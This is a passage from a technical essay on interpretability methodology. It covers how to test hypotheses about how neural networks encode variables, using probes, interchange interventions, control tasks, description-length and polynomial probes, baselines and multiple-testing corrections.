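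| Half the vector, starting from 3 | 3 and 7 tie | 5 | 5, at 31% of the usual length |
| Whole vector, starting from 8 | 7 and 8 tie | 12 | 8, at 2.9 times the usual length |

If we add half the vector from 3 to 7 to the encoding of 3, a network with a categorical encoding should output 3 or 7, but never 5. Adding the full vector to the encoding of 8 distinguishes scalar from circular encodings. A network with a scalar encoding should output 9, the closest digit to 12, while one with a circular encoding should still output 8.

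If digits are encoded on a circle, a rotation by 144° adds 4 modulo 10 to any digit. No fixed vector can do this, because the vector that turns an 8 into a 2 is exactly opposite to the one that turns a 3 into a 7. If an experiment finds that the rotation works from every starting digit and no fixed vector does, that is strong evidence for a circle. Levy and Geva made a comparison of this sort when they edited Llama's digit circles, and an edit based on a linear probe almost never gave the exact answer.

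For a curved encoding, the edit has to follow the curve. Take four coordinates that peak at counts of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The midpoint between the vectors for 3 and 7 lies almost as far from the curve as neighbouring counts lie from each other. Substituting the average activation for 5 stays on the curve, so it should work better than the midpoint. (The Anthropic researchers edited character counts by substituting averages.)

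For a relative frame, the edit reverses a direction, as the Othello vector additions did when they changed "mine" to "yours". We can also test the frame by reversing the player to move and leaving the board unchanged. Legal moves in Othello depend only on which discs belong to the player to move. The predicted moves should therefore stay the same if the later layers use relative labels, but switch to the other player's moves if they use colours.

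### Interchange interventions

To design these edits by hand, we have to guess how the network encodes the variable. An interchange intervention instead takes the new value from a second run of the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition. A program that adds 27 and 64 might compute a variable `carry`, which is 1 because 7 + 4 is more than 9. For 18 + 11, `carry` is 0. If we run the program on 27 + 64 but give `carry` its value from 18 + 11, the answer falls from 91 to 81. If a network follows the program, copying the part of its activations that encodes `carry` from the second sum into the first should also change its answer to 81.

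The right part is rarely a set of individual neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which rotates both activation vectors, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back before the network continues. With φ for the rotation, or for any other invertible map, the steps are

```
z_base   = φ(h_base)
z_source = φ(h_source)
z_new    = z_base, with the chosen coordinates copied from z_source
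h_new    = φ⁻¹(z_new)
```

The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the two outputs agree for every such swap. In practice, researchers learn φ with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to make the network's output after a swap match the program's. The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out swaps for which the outputs agree.

A high score is good evidence that the swapped subspace can control the output in the way the program predicts, but much weaker evidence about how the subspace encodes the variable. Swapping two circle coordinates replaces a 3 with a 7 just as well as swapping ten one-hot coordinates, because the new values are copied from another run. The number of coordinates is a hint, since a circle needs two, but a separate test is needed to find how the values are arranged inside the subspace.

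For the same reason, restricting φ to rotations doesn't rule out circular encodings. Feucht and colleagues call the features that a rotation finds linear because each feature's value is a projection onto a line, but two of those projections together can encode an angle.

A rotation does distinguish relative labels from absolute ones. Suppose a network stores *r* (whether a disc is mine or theirs) and *t* (the player to move), and the proposed program has a variable for the disc's colour, *c* = *r*·*t*. Copying *r* from another position gives the disc the colour that the program predicts only if both positions have the same player to move, which is true of half the pairs in balanced data. If the program instead had a variable for "mine or theirs", its prediction would match the result for every pair.

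A nonlinear map removes this difference. The map from (*r*, *t*) to (*r*·*t*, *t*) is invertible because *t* is never zero. Its first coordinate is the colour, so this one multiplication is enough to make the colour program match every time too, even though its labels are wrong.

### Unrestricted maps make every program fit

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a much more general result. If φ can be any invertible function, any program that solves a task is, under fairly weak assumptions, a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and has, for each possible output, an activation vector that produces it.

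In the proof, one coordinate holds the program's variable and the others identify the input exactly. Swapping that coordinate between two inputs with different values gives a vector that combines the first input's identity with the second input's value. No real input produces that combination, so the map can send it to any unused activation vector. If that vector makes the network output the program's answer, the map has in effect carried out the program's computation.

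Learned maps can do something similar in practice. One experiment used small three-layer networks. The task was to determine, given four vectors, whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. A program that computes both equalities fitted the early layers much better than the third when the maps were linear, but fitted all the layers almost perfectly when they were nonlinear. On a randomly initialised network, the most complex map still had an interchange accuracy of over 80%.

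The second experiment used the Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed program has one variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the program fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly, even though the theorem assumes that the network solves the task and these models don't.

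The maps no longer fit well when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in the maps' training data. This suggests the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. Held-out examples aren't a strong check if they reuse names from the training data.

The obvious solution is to restrict the maps, for instance to linear ones. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace, which may be what the researcher is trying to test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They lean towards the linear assumption for the name task, but say that they can't justify it formally.

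This restriction matters little for most of the encodings considered here. One-hot vectors, scalars, circles and bent curves all lie in linear subspaces, so a rotation can find them if the test swaps enough coordinates. The test would miss the onion-like encoding in recurrent networks, where items share a direction at different magnitudes. It would also work poorly for bracket depth stored as a ratio, because the same depth has different coordinates at different lengths. A failed linear interchange test is therefore evidence against many encodings of the variable, but not all of them.

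### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting the maps doesn't remove every false positive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe "parasite features", which arise when a map combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that controls the output, even though the network doesn't connect the two.

To put numbers on their example, suppose one coordinate of a language model's activations is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. The model makes the verb singular if a second coordinate is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" has the coordinates (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1), so the model correctly produces a singular verb for both.

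If we project "the woman" onto the direction halfway between the two axes and copy that projection into "the man", both coordinates of "the man" increase by 3, giving (0, 2), and the verb becomes plural. This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

The `carry` variable seems to be a real case of an encoding that the network uses but rotations miss. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but earlier searches using rotations had failed to find `carry` in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly larger family of maps, which rotate the activations and then apply an invertible linear map to two coordinates. Swaps with these maps changed the tens digit as expected from the program.

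They then moved activations to points across that two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other, perpendicular diagonal. In the same check on a Pythia model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, however, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

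Removing the `carry` plane from Llama hardly affected its addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores the plane. The maps could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which addition doesn't require. Together, these results make it unlikely that Llama normally uses this plane to carry.

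### Training Llama towards ideal circles

An edit can also fail because it is too narrow, even if the model uses the encoding. On questions that add an offset to a month, Llama 3.1 8B's activations only roughly follow the base-10 circles that probes find for the month, the offset and their total. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making the circles more exact would improve the answers.

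Their 1,074 questions had totals of up to 96. The original model answered every question correctly when the total was at most 12, but only 36.3% overall. Todd and colleagues kept the model's own weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights, called a low-rank adapter, in the MLP of layer 4. The training loss didn't depend on the answers. For each month and each offset, it measured how far the average activation in layer 18 was from its ideal point on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. (A smaller term controlled the spread of the activations around each average.)

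Training used only questions with totals up to 24. Accuracy on the full set rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for the best adapter trained directly on the answers. Both figures come from the best settings found. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on totals from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%.

They also tried other targets in the same layer.

| Training target for month and offset | Accuracy |
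|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles | 73.3% |
| The model's own average positions on the circles, spread further apart | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The numerical values, through a linear probe | 45.9% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles, with the values shuffled | 10.2% |

The controls in the last two rows show that neither the extra training nor circles in general explain the gain. The circles have to be in the right planes, with the values in the right order. But points on a line produced about two-thirds of the gain, so a training improvement alone would be weak evidence for circles over a scalar. Todd and colleagues could also train the circular probes on ordinary sums and use them on months, whereas linear probes for the values didn't transfer.

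#### Why copying the circles failed

To test whether the improved circles were enough to produce better answers, Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model. They ran each question through both models and replaced the original model's coordinates in the eight trained planes with those from the adapted model. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, about the same as after copying a random subspace of equal size.

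This result may not count against the circles, because the planes held the month and the offset, not their total. The model computes the total at layer 18, so the later layers may make little further use of the two inputs. When Todd and colleagues copied the 16 directions along which the two models differed most, accuracy rose to 68.9%.

To find out what those directions encoded, the researchers replaced the activations along them with averages. Averaging by total gave 60.5%, compared with 22.2% by offset and 20.7% by month. Most of the improvement therefore came from a clearer representation of the total, which the training had never targeted.

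The failed patch shows that the circles for month and offset in layer 18 aren't sufficient for the improvement, but it doesn't show that the total has a non-circular encoding. The 73.3% also doesn't show that circles are the whole encoding of any of these variables, because an adapter in layer 4 can change everything the model computes afterwards. A more direct test would copy only the circles for the total, then only the rest of the 16 directions, and compare the results.

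#### A probe's direction is not the encoding's direction

Todd and colleagues found a similar gap when Llama had to break lines at a fixed width. Its average activations for different character counts follow a helix, and training towards an ideal helix cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Even training towards an ideal helix in a random three-dimensional subspace reduced it to 10.6.

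The removal experiments suggest part of the reason. Removing the three directions in which the average activations vary most raised the error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5, while removing the three directions that the probes use to read the helix had little effect at widths up to 150. Evidently the two sets of directions aren't interchangeable, even though both describe the same count.

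A small example shows how they can differ. Let *v* be the count and *u* some other variable, and suppose the stream holds

```
v·(1, 0) + u·(1, 1)
```

The only linear probe that reads *v* exactly has weights (1, −1), because it has to cancel *u*, but the network stores *v* along (1, 0). If we push the activations along the probe's weights until it reads *v* + 1, we add (0.5, −0.5), which raises *v* by 1 but also lowers *u* by 0.5. Since editing along an ordinary probe's weights can change other variables in this way, it is safer to base the edit on the average activations at each value, or on an encoding probe that predicts activations from the variable.

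### Placebo directions in a chess model

Most patching studies compare their edit with an edit along a random direction. This comparison may be too easy, because a random direction in a large residual stream probably has little to do with the output being measured. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) uses a harder comparison.

The study examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without searching ahead. The variable is whether a piece is pinned, meaning it can't move without exposing its own king to check. A linear probe detected pins much better than probes on the raw board, probes on an untrained model or probes with random labels. Shifting the activations along the difference between their averages for pinned and unpinned cases changed the model's estimate of a position's value.

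The placebo was a direction for a broader concept, whether a king is geometrically aligned with a long-range piece such as a rook or bishop, as it is in every pin. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, yet an edit of the same size along it changed the model's estimate more. The model may still use pins, but the effect of the pin edit isn't evidence of that if the placebo edit has a larger effect.

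The effect of the edits also depended on which output was measured. They often moved the estimated value into a different bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. Showing that the model uses pins to choose a move would require evidence from the moves. The edits also had their strongest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate, both in this model and in a 9-million-parameter version. Editing only at the probe's most accurate layer could therefore miss the strongest effect.

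A change in the top prediction isn't enough either, because an edit that causes one can evidently also damage other things the model has to get right. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), patches based on probe directions changed a model's top prediction in at least 95% of runs at every layer. But in 24% to 40% of runs, depending on the layer, the patched model's top prediction was not a valid placement on the original board.

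Test inputs can mislead in the same way. *Fork around and find out part 3* describes an attention head in the chess model Maia-3. Earlier causal tests had suggested that the head detects knight forks, where one knight attacks two pieces. Positions designed to challenge that interpretation showed that the head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves. The earlier tests hadn't distinguished between the two possibilities.

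### Controls for an encoding claim

Each control below addresses a different way for an intervention to succeed without the proposed encoding being right.

| Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Apply partial edits, and reuse each edit from several starting values | The outputs fit a rival encoding equally well |
| Make an edit of the same size for a related variable | The effect is as large or larger |
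| Learn the same type of map on an untrained network | Interchange accuracy stays high |
| Learn a map for a program that the network shouldn't follow | That program fits too |
| Test on new names, numbers or combinations | The edit stops working |
| Remove the proposed subspace | The network performs as well as before |
| Score the final output, including parts that should not change | Only an intermediate score changes, or unrelated behaviour breaks |

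An untrained network is a useful control because some methods pass it easily and others fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work on chess and Othello models that used dictionaries, which break activations into many features that are rarely active together. The best dictionaries for a trained chess model scored 0.85 on board reconstruction, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialised model. Unrestricted alignment maps fail this control.

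Only the first row of the table tests how the values are arranged. A subspace could pass the tests in all the other rows whether it encodes the variable as a one-hot vector, a circle or some other curve. To claim that the encoding is a circle, a researcher needs to show that rotations work where fixed shifts fail, with both edits confined to the same subspace and matched in size.

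## How to choose probe families for a candidate program

An intervention can only test an encoding that someone has already proposed, usually based on a probe. Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful that probe should be.

### The case for weak probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe has read a property from the network or has learned to compute it itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The probes read the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

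A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
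| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, mostly did not.

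The large MLP also often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signals for "name" and "plural", which a linear probe is less able to do. The MLP probes for disc colour in Othello-GPT probably succeeded by combining signals in a similar way.

Hewitt and Liang's own results suggest caution about taking high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property, as Barez and colleagues do. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on that layer had 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6, even though the layer had learned nothing about how context affects a word's tag.

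### Random labels also measure the encoding

Using control tasks to evaluate a probe assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its probing method looked unselective, reaching 74.48% on random tags, even though the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

For program variables, we can calculate how far the assumption fails. Suppose we again use the noise-free digits from 0 to 9, assign each digit a different random number from 0 to 9, and train a linear regression to predict the assigned numbers. After we subtract their mean, the assigned numbers form a vector that points in a random direction in a nine-dimensional space. If the encoding varies in *d* dimensions, the regression therefore explains an average of *d*/9 of their variance.

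| Encoding | R² for the real digits | Average R² for shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1 | 0.11 |
| Curved, half circle | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Circular, period 10 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Categorical | 1 | 1 |

The probe is the same in every row, so the differences come only from the encoding. If a linear probe has no selectivity on this task, the reason may be that the network gives every value its own dimension, rather than a flaw in the probe.

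### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing differently. For them, a probe estimates the mutual information between the activations and a variable, which is the number of bits by which the activations reduce our uncertainty about the variable. Apart from sampling error, a probe can only underestimate it:

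```
information ≥ entropy of the variable − cross-entropy of the probe
```

The cross-entropy is the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain when we rely on the probe's predictions. Suppose bracket depth runs from 0 to 4, with depths 0 and 4 each occurring an eighth of the time and the other three a quarter each. The entropy is then 2.25 bits. A probe with a cross-entropy of 1.25 bits shows that the activations contain at least 1 bit about the depth, and one with a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits shows that they contain at least 2. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter. On this view, there is nothing wrong with a probe that learns the task, because it can only use information the activations contain.

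Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best strategy on random tags is to memorise them, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though memory is part of knowing a language. On the misread plurals, they reply that weaker probes make more errors overall and so mislead researchers more often.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, if different inputs always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the input does. Depth is a function of the brackets so far. If the vector at some position identifies those brackets, a perfect probe will find all 2.25 bits whether or not the network has computed the depth, so we would learn nothing about the network from the result. They conclude that researchers should work out how to measure ease of extraction, but they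 leave that problem open.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, whose vectors don't. BERT's vectors identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's. Yet their estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five of 11 languages and slightly lower in the other six, which they attribute to limited training data. Even the most accurate probe's result therefore depends partly on how easily the probe could learn.

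*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls, so the two camps disagree less about controls than about what the score is for. Testing a candidate program requires the strongest probe to check whether the depth is recoverable, and restricted probes to check how the network encodes it.

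### Description length as a middle course

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much data the probe needed to reach it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) capture both in one measure, description length. This is the number of bits it takes to send a data set's labels to someone who already has the activations.

In one version, the sender splits the data into blocks and sends the first block of labels uncompressed. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, use the predictions to compress the next one, retrain on both blocks, and continue. With *m* labels in the first block and *K* possible labels, the total is

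```
L = m·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(labels in block i, by a probe trained on all earlier blocks)
```

The earlier a probe becomes accurate, the shorter the message. Voita and Titov argue that probes therefore don't need to be tuned for selectivity, and they illustrate this with one of the unselective MLPs from the control-task experiments.

Description length can also distinguish encodings that get the same final score. Without noise, a linear regression learns a scalar encoding of the ten digits from examples of two different digits. To learn a categorical encoding, it needs all ten, which takes about 29 random examples on average. The choice of family still matters, because a linear probe can't compress exclusive-or labels however much data it has.

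### Nonlinear probes that survive a change of coordinates

When linear probes fail, the usual next step is an MLP, but Lee and Kondor's theorem about affine changes of coordinates is a reason to try polynomials first. They motivate the theorem with a result that, under mild conditions, an affine map connects the final-layer activations of any two models that produce identical outputs. They prove this only for the final layer, and say that middle layers may have other symmetries. Most program variables would be in the middle layers, so I would treat trying polynomials first as only a sensible default there.

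The theorem also assumes that adding two probes from the family gives another probe in the family. Fixed-width MLPs don't meet this condition, because the sum of two MLPs is a wider MLP. A change of coordinates does turn one fixed-width MLP into another of the same width, since the first layer can absorb the change. The theorem therefore gives no reason to rule out MLPs.

Lee and Kondor tested polynomial probes on tasks where they knew the required degree. For an exclusive-or hidden in 64 dimensions, a linear probe was 50.1% accurate and a quadratic probe was 100% accurate. They also placed 2*N* points around a circle with alternating labels. Probes of degree *N* − 1 did no better than chance, while probes of degree *N* were at least 98.5% accurate. The parity of ten digits on one circle is the case *N* = 5, so quadratic, cubic and quartic probes would fail on it, as linear ones do.

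A full quadratic probe on a stream of 512 dimensions has 131,841 weights, which invites overfitting. A single product is much smaller:

```
g(h) = (a·h + a₀)(b·h + b₀) + c·h + c₀
```

This has about 1,500 weights. Lee and Kondor compared the two on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on the product of two features. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to both words, and combined the 60 scores. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Across three Pythia models, a linear combination reached 0.73 to 0.76, a full quadratic 0.82 to 0.87, and a single product 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it was overfitting.

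### Why small samples favour linear probes

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, seem at first to give a reason to avoid nonlinear probes. They probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age in 72 settings, each with 300 sentences. Depending on the setting, 10%, 30% or all of the sentences contained a marker such as "man" or "woman". The rest were neutral and had random labels.

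| Probe | Median AUC difference from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Settings with a detected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Kernel | −0.068 | 0 | 46 of 72 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | −0.015 | 4 | 53 of 72 |

The kernel probe classifies an example by its similarity to the training examples. Three of the MLP's four gains were on BERT, and the largest was 0.035.

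Nonlinear probes had little to gain on these labels. Hai and Li model each group of marked sentences as a cluster, with the same spread in both groups and the neutral sentences centred halfway between them. They prove that no classifier can beat the best linear one under these assumptions. Extra flexibility can then only add noise, and it adds a lot of noise with 300 examples in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

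A linear probe stays at chance on an exclusive-or, no matter how much data it is trained on. The results from the 72 settings support preferring linear probes when data are scarce and the variable is already linear, but they don't show that a variable is absent when a linear probe fails on it. Hai and Li recommend nonlinear probes as a diagnostic when the linear probe does worse than expected.

### A selection procedure

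The procedure below combines these results with those for compiled and trained networks. None of the papers proposes the whole procedure, so it is a suggestion and not an established method.

1. List the encodings that the program's neighbouring operations make plausible. Averaging produces scalars and ratios, matching needs a distinct direction for each value, and a threshold works well on a scalar.
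2. List other labels that would serve the same purpose in the program, such as a relative value, a remainder, a ratio or a difference.
3. Fit several probe families to each label, with the same examples and the same tuning effort, and add data until the scores stop rising.
4. Repeat the fits on an untrained network, on shuffled labels and on the input alone.
5. Test the probes on values and sequence lengths that were missing from their training data.
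6. If an MLP beats the linear probes by more than it does on the baselines, look for a label or a geometry that lets a simpler probe catch up.
7. Intervene, with edits that would have different effects under the encodings that remain.

### Working through bracket depth

Suppose the candidate program computes `depth = opens - closes`, with brackets nested at most four deep, and then decides which brackets may come next. Suppose also openings and closings are equally likely, except that depth 0 forces an opening and depth 4 forces a closing. The five depths then occur in a long string with the frequencies used above, and their entropy is 2.25 bits.

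#### Encodings and labels

A head that averages all earlier tokens would store the depth divided by the length, as the small trained networks did. That ratio would be enough to decide whether a bracket may close, because the decision needs only a threshold. If the program also had to match each closing bracket to its opening bracket, a head would need to compare depths for equality, and a categorical, circular or curved encoding would become more plausible.

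Some alternative labels add nothing. The room left, `4 - depth`, is a linear function of the depth, so any linear regression that can read one can read the other. The numbers of openings and closings can also be read linearly from the depth and the position, because their difference is the depth and their sum is the number of brackets so far. A linear probe therefore can't tell whether the network stores the two counts or the depth and the position. The ratio of depth to length is different, because no linear probe can convert it into the depth at every length.

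#### Baselines

Every bracket changes the depth by one, so the position alone determines whether the depth is odd or even. A probe for the parity of the depth could therefore be perfectly accurate on the embeddings, before the network has combined any tokens. For the depth itself, always guessing the same value is right at most 25% of the time, but guessing from the position and the current token is right 50% of the time. The position and current token supply 1.25 of the 2.25 bits of information in the depth, so a probe is evidence that the network has combined information across positions only if it recovers some of the remaining bit.

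Input-only baselines can be high in other fields too. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, probed networks that predict the properties of molecules. A linear regression on the elements in a molecule and the number of atoms, without any network, explains about 87% of the variance in one of these properties. Steier tried to subtract the contribution of these inputs from the activations with a linear regression. Probes built from decision trees could still predict average atomic mass, which depends only on a molecule's elements and their proportions, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. Steier calls these scores inflated and recommends linear probes after such a subtraction. Another reading is that the subtraction removed only the linear part of the contribution, and the trees found the rest. Either way, reporting the input-only score separately is safer than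 relying on the subtraction.

The control task for words doesn't work here, because the vocabulary has only two brackets and a probe would just learn one random label for each. Assigning a random label to each combination of position and bracket better tests how much the probe can memorise. Shuffling the five depth values among themselves helps to show how many dimensions the encoding uses, as with the digits.

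A third option is to shuffle the labels across all examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times for each probe. For regressions, it reports how much lower the error is with real labels than with shuffled ones, as a fraction of the shuffled-label error. If the average error is 0.3 with real depths and 1.2 with shuffled ones, the score is 1 − 0.3/1.2, or 0.75.

A linear probe for depth divided by length may succeed even on the untrained network. Before training, attention scores are usually close to zero, so each head averages the earlier tokens with nearly equal weights, which is how to compute this ratio. Success on the untrained network would mean that training didn't have to create the variable, but the trained network could still use it.

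#### Held-out lengths and depths

We can train the probes on strings of up to 50 tokens and test them on strings of 51 to 150. On the longer strings, a regression for depth should still work if the model encodes depth as a scalar, but its predictions should shrink towards zero if the model encodes a ratio. To test for a categorical encoding, we can leave out depth 3 during training. If the encoding is categorical, the regression would predict roughly the average of the other depths for depth 3, as it did for the digit 7 when that was left out.

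The choice of test data can change the conclusion even for well-known results. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues note that vector arithmetic on the older GloVe word vectors solved 75% of word analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

#### When the MLP does better

An MLP probe's advantage over a simpler probe is informative only when compared with its advantage on a baseline. On Othello-GPT, MLP probes for disc colour beat linear ones by 18.7 points, but on a network with random weights the gap was no more than about three points. That pattern suggested a problem with the linear probe's labels or its geometry, and the labels turned out to be at fault. In one of Hewitt and Liang's tasks, which was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, an MLP beat the simpler probe by 3.3 points on the real task and by 10.6 on the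 control task, so extra capacity could explain its advantage.

When a model stores depth as a ratio, a linear regression does poorly on inputs of mixed lengths. A single-product probe would be exact if it can read both the position and the ratio, because depth is their product. The next step is to fit a separate linear regression at each length. If these all work and their weights grow in proportion to length, the researcher can relabel the data with depth divided by length, and one linear regression will then work at every length.

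#### Reading the results

| Result | Reading it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Depth right 50% of the time, parity always right | Only the position and the current token are readable | Other layers and positions |
| Regression for depth works at new lengths and on the missing depth | Scalar, or a gently bent curve | Whether one threshold can isolate depth 2 |
| Regression for depth fails at new lengths, but regression for depth divided by length works | Ratio | Change the ratio and watch which brackets the network allows |
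| Regression works on familiar depths but returns their average for the missing one | Categorical | Edit halfway from depth 1 to depth 3 |
| Regression is poor even at one length, but a linear classifier is accurate | Circular, or a strongly bent curve | Plot the average activations and compute their spectrum |
| An MLP or single-product probe wins, and wins by much less on the baselines | The label combines two stored variables | Separate linear probes for each value of the second variable |
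| Random labels for position and bracket score as high as the real ones | The probe is memorising | More data or a smaller probe |

Each reading is a hypothesis about encoding, and an intervention is still needed to test whether the network uses that encoding. As with the digits, a halfway edit can distinguish a scalar encoding from a categorical one, but only if the depths involved produce different outputs. The same brackets are legal at depths 1, 2 and 3, so an edit from 1 towards 3 would need some other output that differs between them. An edit halfway from 0 to 4 is better, because closing is illegal at 0, opening is illegal at 4, and both are legal at 2. A mixture of 0 and 4 might also allow both, so the researcher should also edit a quarter of the way and compare the result with ordinary behaviour at depth 1.

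### When failure is evidence of absence

A failed probe lowers the probability that the network stores the variable. The size of the drop depends on which encodings the probe could have detected, so the variety of probes matters more than their number. As an invented example, suppose a researcher starts at 50%, and linear probes for depth would detect 60% of the plausible encodings. If they fail, the probability falls to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Nine more linear probes with the same labels would leave it at 29%, because they would detect the same encodings. If the full set of probe families and labels would detect 95% of the plausible encodings, and all of them failed, the probability would fall to about 5%.

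The calculation also assumes that each probe had enough data. Hai and Li give a formula for the number of test examples needed to detect a weak signal in a balanced yes-or-no label. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, it comes to

```
n ≈ 2.06 / (AUC − 0.5)²
```

An AUC of 0.6 needs about 206 test examples, and an AUC of 0.55 about 824. The paper's version of cross-validation, which reuses the data for training and testing, roughly doubles both numbers. A null result on 100 examples should count as "underpowered", meaning the test could easily have missed the effect.

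A researcher can test the probes' sensitivity directly by planting an artificial copy of the depth in the real activations, in each plausible encoding and at a realistic strength, and rerunning the probes. If the probes miss the planted copy, their failure on the original activations means little, but it begins to count as evidence that the depth is absent if they find the copy in every encoding, at every layer and relevant position. The test has to cover positions because a model may encode a variable at only some of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, encoded the line width only at line breaks.

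Even then, the evidence rules out only the variables and encodings on the list. A network that handles brackets well may be running another program, just as the small sorting network worked without the rank that Tracr's program uses. The case that the candidate program's variables are absent is stronger when the researcher can find the other program's variables with the same probes.

### The cost of trying many encodings

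Each added label or probe family makes a false positive more likely. Five families, four labels and 12 layers make 240 tests, of which about 12 would pass at the 5% level even if the activations held no information about the labels. When Hai and Li ran groups of 24 uncorrected tests on pure noise, at least one test in the group gave a false positive 83% to 95% of the time. An earlier version of their test was worse, with false-positive rates of 22% to 37% per test, because it treated five random splits of the same data as independent. With a corrected noise estimate and a threshold of 0.05/24, the chance of any false positive in a group fell to 3% or less.

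A simple precaution is to search for the encoding on one part of the data, choose the single best candidate, and test it once on data not used in the search. The report should include the number of combinations tried. For bracket depth, the final test should also use new lengths, since new strings of the same length share most of the accidental patterns in the search data.

With enough candidate labels, one will probably be correlated with a different variable that the network stores. Statistical corrections don't remove this risk, and fresh data will confirm the correlation. For example, depth and the ratio of depth to length are nearly interchangeable if all test strings have similar lengths. Searching over very flexible labels can go wrong in the same way as using unrestricted alignment maps, which make almost any program fit. A label found by a long search should therefore predict something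 the search didn't use, such as which neurons alternate between turns in Othello-GPT, or how the output changes after an edit.
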